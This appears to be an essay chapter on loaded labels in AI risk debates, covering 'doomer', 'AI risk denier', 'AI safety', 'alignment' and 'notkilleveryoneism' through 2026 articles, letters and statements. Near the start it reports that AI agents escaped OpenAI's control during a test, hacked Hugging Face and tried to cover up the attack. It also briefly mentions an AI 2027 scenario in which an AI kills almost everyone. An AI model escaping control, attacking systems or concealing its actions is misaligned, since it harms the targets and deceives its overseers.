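People who worry about AI have their own insult for their opponents, "AI risk deniers". One commenter on the LessWrong post imagined critics defending "doomer" by saying that the other side had started the name-calling with that phrase. Another asked whether anybody had really said that, and the first could recall only one meme. By 14 September 2026 the phrase had appeared in a headline in *The Nation*.

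In ordinary use, a denier rejects something the evidence has already established, as Holocaust deniers do. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, does give evidence of the risk. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked the technology company Hugging Face. A later investigation found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and tried to cover it up. Anyone who still says that AI agents pose no risk is denying something well established.

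But the hack does not show that AI might cause human extinction, which is the only claim many sceptics doubt. "AI risk" covers both claims, so a writer can prove the modest one and then call people deniers for rejecting the other. Futrelle opens by comparing the incidents to cockroaches, where one visible insect means an infestation, to argue that more incidents are coming. The comparison may also make readers feel slightly disgusted.

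### Where the labels stand now

The three questions from the discussion of capital punishment give these results:

| Label | Does the description fit? | Do the parties share the verdict? | Is either in dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomer | It fits people who think catastrophe very likely, but not everyone who thinks it worth preventing | No. Those so called think their alarm reasonable | Yes, whenever the argument is about the size of the risk |
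| Accelerationist | It fits people who want faster AI, but not everyone who thinks the danger overblown | No. Some are proud of the name and others condemn it | Yes, if the argument is about how fast to go |
| Decel | It fits people who want to slow AI, but not everyone whose proposals might delay it | No. Many think slowing down would be prudent | Yes, for the same reason |
| AI risk denier | It fits people who say there is no danger, but not those who doubt only extinction | Mostly. Few people admire the denial of established facts | Yes, if the argument is about whether the risk is established |

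Journalists now use some of these names as ordinary labels. In September 2026 the news agency AFP wrote a guide to the "AI wars", published as eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026). Its heading "The doomers" covers both Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most advanced AI. The guide mentions the computer scientist Yann LeCun under the accelerationists because he thinks warnings of existential danger are overblown, though someone can think that without wanting to go faster. The most flattering heading, "Proceeding with caution", covers OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. AFP describes these companies as walking a fine line, but a hurried reader could conclude that they are the cautious ones and that people asking for caution are doomers.

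"Doomer" is also still used as an insult. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI might kill everyone. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected over 10,000 tweets from the weeks that followed and reports that attacks on effective altruism as a "doomer cult" rose sharply. He thinks people with ties to the AI industry and the White House drove much of this. Johnston sides with the people under attack, and he searched for accounts already promoting the attacks, so his sample cannot show how common the attacks were among users in general. We would also expect a sudden rise after a famous resignation even if nobody had coordinated it.

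### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted AI extinction scenarios in print since 2018. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him calling discussion of the threat "unmoored" from several sciences and complaining that parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities had "jumped the shark". On 20 September 2026 Alexander told Pinker that he had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate.

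In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) praised Alexander's integrity and denied ever having called him paranoid, but stood by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". He added that attacking an idea is not attacking a person. That is true, but "doomer" names a kind of person, so "extinction scenarios" would have been a better term for the idea.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and said he would have liked to read it back to him on a stage and watch him "squirm". He also wrote that holding to a position can be admirable but that Pinker was "just being stubborn", which is close to Russell's conjugation. Unlike Russell's speaker, Alexander gave reasons. By his account, Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would become much more capable, and each time it did. If so,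 Pinker has underestimated AI's progress, which supports one step in the case for extinction risk, but a more capable AI might still not have the goal of killing anyone.

Pinker and Alexander also had a real argument, which can be stated without loaded words. In his letter, Pinker objects that the scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can keep growing until it amounts to omniscience. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human level.

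On 23 November, Pinker replied at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He begins with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped write. In one of its endings, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker calls this an "AI doomsday", which is loaded but fair, since it is hard to think of a better short description. He then reports that Alexander has put the probability of extinction between one in five and one in three.

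For readers who already know those figures, "doomer" adds nothing about what Alexander believes, and it may mislead them. At one in three, he thinks survival is twice as likely as extinction, and at one in five, four times as likely. He gave the figure of about 33% in a 2023 post, where he wrote that it was "very plausible that we die, but more likely that we survive". With the brackets in that post's title, he both denies being a doomer and half admits it. In the text, he uses "the doomers" for more pessimistic people he has been arguing with, but Pinker's "doomer scenarios" include Alexander's.

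The figures are still alarming. One in five is worse odds than a round of Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver, and anyone who thinks the estimate absurd should say why. Calling someone a "doomer" suggests that the estimate comes from a gloomy temperament and not from evidence. Pinker makes that charge openly when he calls such odds "moods with decimal points", a phrase quoted in a satirical scorecard, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026). An open charge at least invites a reply, because people can ask Alexander what his number is based on.

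Robbins, writing as Ayn Rand, complains that the two men agree that AI is dangerous, that governments should regulate it and that they should not ban it. This overstates the agreement, since Alexander supports campaigning for a global pause, and the scorecard later describes him as contemplating a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. But both men want regulation, which a reader would be unlikely to guess from "doomer" or "AI risk denier".

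## Names for the field: "AI safety" and "AI notkilleveryoneism"

Many of the people whom outsiders call doomers would rather be known by their work, which for years they called "AI safety". Hardly anyone finds that name insulting, but because almost everyone approves of safety, people with quite different concerns want the name for their own work.

### How the name changed hands

David Krueger (2026), in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, writes as a member of what he calls the AI existential safety community, people concerned that AI might destroy the world or cause human extinction. In his view, this community adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015 to make its concern respectable by broadening it. Under the new name, people who worried about superintelligent machines worked in the same field as people who stopped self-driving cars from crashing.

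The broadening succeeded to the point of diluting the term "AI safety". When Krueger became a founding research director of the British government's AI institute, he found that his counterpart, Yarin Gal, accepted the label "AI safety researcher" but not the one with "existential" in it. People had popularised the longer name to undo the dilution, which had seemed useful a few years earlier. The longer name survives in scholarly writing, such as in the subtitle of *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, but in conversation people tend to shorten it to "AI safety".

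Others in the community turned to "AI alignment", by which they meant the problem of stopping a superintelligent AI from pursuing goals that conflict with those of its makers or humanity. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "alignment" had become the more popular term and was more specific to existential risk. More recently, a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

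Landau-Taylor gives a harsher account, in which groups with smaller concerns than extinction "co-opted" first "AI safety" and then "alignment" to borrow the authority of the terms' original users. "Co-opted" is itself loaded, because it assumes that the names belonged to those original users, who had invited the newcomers in if Krueger is right.

### Why everyone wants "safety"

"Safety" is what Bentham called a eulogistic name, one that implies approval of the thing it names. Few people oppose safety itself, so those who object to a safety rule usually say that it costs too much or does not work. The word is also vague about who is to be safe and from what. A man whom the police arrest because of a faulty face-recognition match may wonder why "AI safety" covers a hypothetical superintelligence but not his case.

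A critic of AI safety therefore has the same problem as Bentham's politician, who could not easily attack an "improvement". According to Krueger, the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry avoided this problem by associating "AI safety" with "wokeness", and so dismissed worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction too. This is close to a quasi-definition, since they tried to change how people felt about the name. The association had some basis, because racial and gender bias had been major targets of early safety work on language models. Krueger is unsure how well the attack succeeded, but says it led to some rebranding as "AI security".

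In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that the new name reflected serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The disclaimer about bias fits Krueger's account, though the government may have had other reasons too. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, also said that the institute's work would not change. If so, the new name mainly changed how that work sounded. "Security" usually suggests protection from people who mean harm, so it fits a criminal who asks a chatbot for help with a bomb better than an AI system that causes a disaster nobody wanted.

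The US Commerce Department followed in June 2025, when it turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had for too long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The British had chosen "security" as the more acceptable word, but Lutnick treated it as a pretext. The new American name also used "innovation" as a term of praise, though Bentham's politician had used the same word to defeat a reform.

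### What should the field include?

One response to the dispute is to define the field broadly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition would include work on biased algorithms, invasions of privacy and lost jobs, as well as work on terrorism and AI systems that escape human control.

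The definition is broad but leaves out some work on AI. Whether a government has the right to make decisions by algorithm is a question of legitimacy, which is separate from harm. People designing new forms of political representation with AI are trying to do good, which may not involve preventing harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of "AI safety" it would be best to have, and do not claim that researchers already use the term this way. They find that many researchers define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems, while others treat it as a branch of safety engineering. They judge a concept by two tests, the first of which is whether it explains why the field's central projects belong together. A philosopher who asks whether AI agents would seek power has little in common with a programmer who detects unusual inputs, except that both want to prevent harm. An engineering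 definition would exclude the philosopher, along with people who design licensing rules for AI.

The second test is whether the concept helps reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundaries of a field affect which research gets priority and which experts governments listen to. If officials consult "AI safety" experts and the name covers only catastrophe, they may not think to invite people who study discrimination. Under the broad definition, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say, funders and officials would judge each project on its merits.

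This proposal would extend the approval that goes with "safety" to more things, so it resembles a persuasive definition. But it is openly presented as a recommended change and supported with reasons, which makes a persuasive definition fair.

Their weakest step is from the broad name to judgement on the merits. A foundation with ten million pounds for AI safety could spend it all on whatever harm is easiest to measure and truthfully report that it had funded AI safety. People who fear extinction are worried about exactly this. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also oppose a separate discipline for existential risk under any other label, which seems to go too far. Cardiologists specialise without implying that skin disease is unimportant. (They do not call cardiology "medicine", however, and the complaint about a narrow field with a broad name is a fair one.)

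*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes how the meaning of "AI safety" has changed, without recommending one. The term "concept creep" comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. A concept creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of thing, and vertically when they apply it to milder cases. For example, "bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker child. It crept horizontally when people applied it to adults at work, and vertically when they stopped requiring the aggression to be repeated or intended.

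Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, in which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that "safety" in AI has crept horizontally to cover systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically to cover harm to people's moods and emotional wellbeing.

On this account, the people worried about extinction are newcomers too. Landau-Taylor's story starts with them, and others arrive later, whereas Fearnley and Habli start with engineers who were assessing nuclear plants and aircraft long before anyone spoke of AI safety. Which group looks like the intruder depends on where the story begins.

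Engineers certainly have the older claim to the general word "safety", but that does not show that the meaning of "AI safety" crept in the way Fearnley and Habli describe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that some people have defined the field by catastrophe for as long as the phrase has existed. If so, existential risk did not creep into the meaning of "AI safety". Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with safety in AI, so the difference they describe is partly a difference in subject, not only a change over time.

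They see benefits and costs in the wider meaning. It encourages developers to look for harms that older methods would miss, and to say which ones they have dealt with. It also causes disputes. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the governments' declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun", which makes the word too broad to help anyone choose between them.

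### Two meanings of "alignment"

"Alignment" also sounds like praise, because we assume that someone aligned with us is on our side. In one common technical sense, however, an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants, so a perfectly aligned system could help a dictator find dissidents. In a broader sense, an aligned system has goals that are good for humanity. Some companies also use the word for training a chatbot to be more helpful.

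A speaker can exploit this ambiguity. Suppose a company shows that its model follows instructions reliably and announces that the model is aligned. The evidence supports the narrow claim, but many listeners will hear the broad one, and if a critic objects, the company can say it meant only the narrow one. "Strategic polysemy" is a recent name for using a word's related senses in this way. The ambiguity alone does not prove a strategy, since researchers need short words and often disagree about them in good faith. We would want evidence that the company knew how the public would understand the word and was content not to clarify it.

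The negative form, "misaligned", has the opposite fault of being too mild. It can describe an AI that kills people, but people also use it for car wheels that need adjusting.

### A name that nobody would steal

In October 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* (Soares, 2022) that he avoided "safety" and preferred "alignment", but that "alignment" was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill". Two of his objections to "safety" were that it made people think of an AI that is harmless because it is useless, and that it attracted people who would never take a risk, however large the benefit. His own goal was a very good future, and avoiding disaster was only part of that.

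When Soares does call an artificial general intelligence (AGI) "safe", he means, following Yudkowsky, that launching it has at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That is a far lower standard than people apply to aircraft. Soares's defence is that anyone who got the risk that low, in a system powerful enough to matter, would have solved most of the problem and could easily reduce the risk much further. He compares it to a randomised computation that gives the right answer 51% of the time. If a programmer runs it 10,000 times and takes the majority answer, the result will be right about 98% of the time, provided that the runs are independent. The comparison is loose, because nobody can rerun a launch that has killed a billion people. Even if the defence is sound, a reader who sees only the word "safe" will badly misunderstand him.

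Yudkowsky complained that "AI safety" had come to mean "short-term publishable, fundable, 'relatable' topics affiliated with academic-left handwringing". Someone pointed out that those topics are usually called "AI ethics". "Handwringing" assumes that the worries are idle, which the people who have them would deny. According to Landau-Taylor, Yudkowsky coined "AI notkilleveryoneism" to have a name nobody could co-opt.

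The word "notkilleveryoneism" was in use by 21 March 2023, when MIRI published a post about a kind of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". The post does not introduce the word as new, so it was probably already circulating. Later that month, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) told *Time* readers that he meant safety "in the sense of 'not killing literally everyone'".

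The argument for the name "AI notkilleveryoneism" is that it specifies the harm. A researcher who studies biased hiring software is unlikely to use it for their own work. Bentham said that someone who cannot find a suitable single word can always use several, and Yudkowsky did this, joining the words into one.

The name "AI notkilleveryoneism", though, leaves out existential risks in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. An AI that kept eight billion people as pets would meet the goal the name states. Soares's complaint that "safety" treats part of the goal as the whole applies more strongly here. *AI Notkilleveryoneism*, a short blog post from May 2023, welcomes the new openness about the danger but adds that it still feels odd to discuss stakes "higher than merely killing all humans".

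Some people who take the danger seriously also object that "AI notkilleveryoneism" suggests too much. One critic thought it less than 50% likely that AI systems would kill literally everyone even if they took over the world, because they might care slightly about humans or have reasons to keep some alive for trade. The critic still saw a substantial chance of at least a billion deaths. To show why the name misleads, the critic imagined someone who works to stop Vladimir Putin from gaining power but describes the job as stopping Putin from killing everyone in the United States. Listeners would assume that the speaker expected Putin to do that.

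A defender of "AI notkilleveryoneism" can reply that the name describes a goal, as "fire prevention" does. A person can work on fire prevention while expecting most houses to be fine, and can likewise use this name without predicting that we are all going to die.

The name "fire prevention" assumes nothing in dispute, because everyone agrees that houses sometimes burn down. "AI notkilleveryoneism" assumes that AI might well kill everyone unless someone works to prevent it. It implies this without predicting it, because people expect a speaker to mention a danger only if it is worth mentioning. If a caterer tells wedding guests that he specialises in not poisoning people, they will worry about the food, even though he hasn't predicted that anyone will be poisoned. The name is harmless among people who accept its assumption, but using it in an argument with Steven Pinker, who rejects that assumption,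 would take for granted the point in dispute.

The name has not spread far. Landau-Taylor says that it failed to catch on among the people it was meant for, and one forum post about it was titled "'notkilleveryoneism' sounds dumb". A government ministry seems unlikely to use it. Its failure to impress officials and funders also helps explain why rival groups, who want a name that does, have not taken it for themselves.

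### "Short-term" and "long-term"

People have also tried to keep the name "AI safety" and divide the field by time, calling discrimination and car crashes "short-term" problems and existential risk a "long-term" one. Krueger objects that this built in the assumption that existential risk was far off, which never seemed right to him. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposes abandoning the similar terms "near-term" and "long-term", since many experts expect the decisive developments within this decade.

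"Long-term" can mean that an effect lasts a long time or that it is far in the future. Extinction is permanent, so it is a long-term effect even if it happens next year. But a minister choosing between a short-term problem and a long-term one will probably think the second can wait, and people disagree about whether it can.

Even careful writers find it hard to avoid labels that assume when a harm will occur. Fearnley and Habli avoid taking sides on how far "safety" should extend, but they write of "speculative long-term existential risks". Yudkowsky thinks the danger may be close, yet he dismissed other people's topics as "short-term". Calling the danger "imminent" would also assume what is in dispute. Writers can leave the date open by using plain descriptions such as "harms from systems already in use" or "human extinction".

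### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. Pinker signed it two months after calling most of the "doomer scenarios" preposterous, so the signatories probably didn't all have the same danger in mind.

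The signatories do argue for their verdict, at least in part. Their statement says that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The signatories would normally have to prove that self-improving AI is dangerous, but Anthropic has granted that premise in its own warnings, so they can use it against Anthropic without begging the question. An accelerationist who thinks such AI is harmless has not granted the premise, and might sign only because he thinks the company is hypocritical.

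The charge of hypocrisy does not settle whether Anthropic makes the world less safe. A company in this position can reply that if others are going to build the technology anyway, it is better for a careful developer to build it first. That argument may be self-serving, but to answer it the signatories would have to show that joining the race makes a disaster more likely than staying out.

They also need to say what they mean by "safe". Engineers in the nuclear industry and elsewhere write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Fearnley and Habli hope that AI developers will use safety cases to specify which harms they have considered and what level of risk they accept. "Not a safe AI company" could mean that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals, or that no company racing to build self-improving AI is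 safe. The charge of racing supports the second claim, which would apply to any competitor doing the same, so it gives investors no reason to buy shares in one of those competitors instead.
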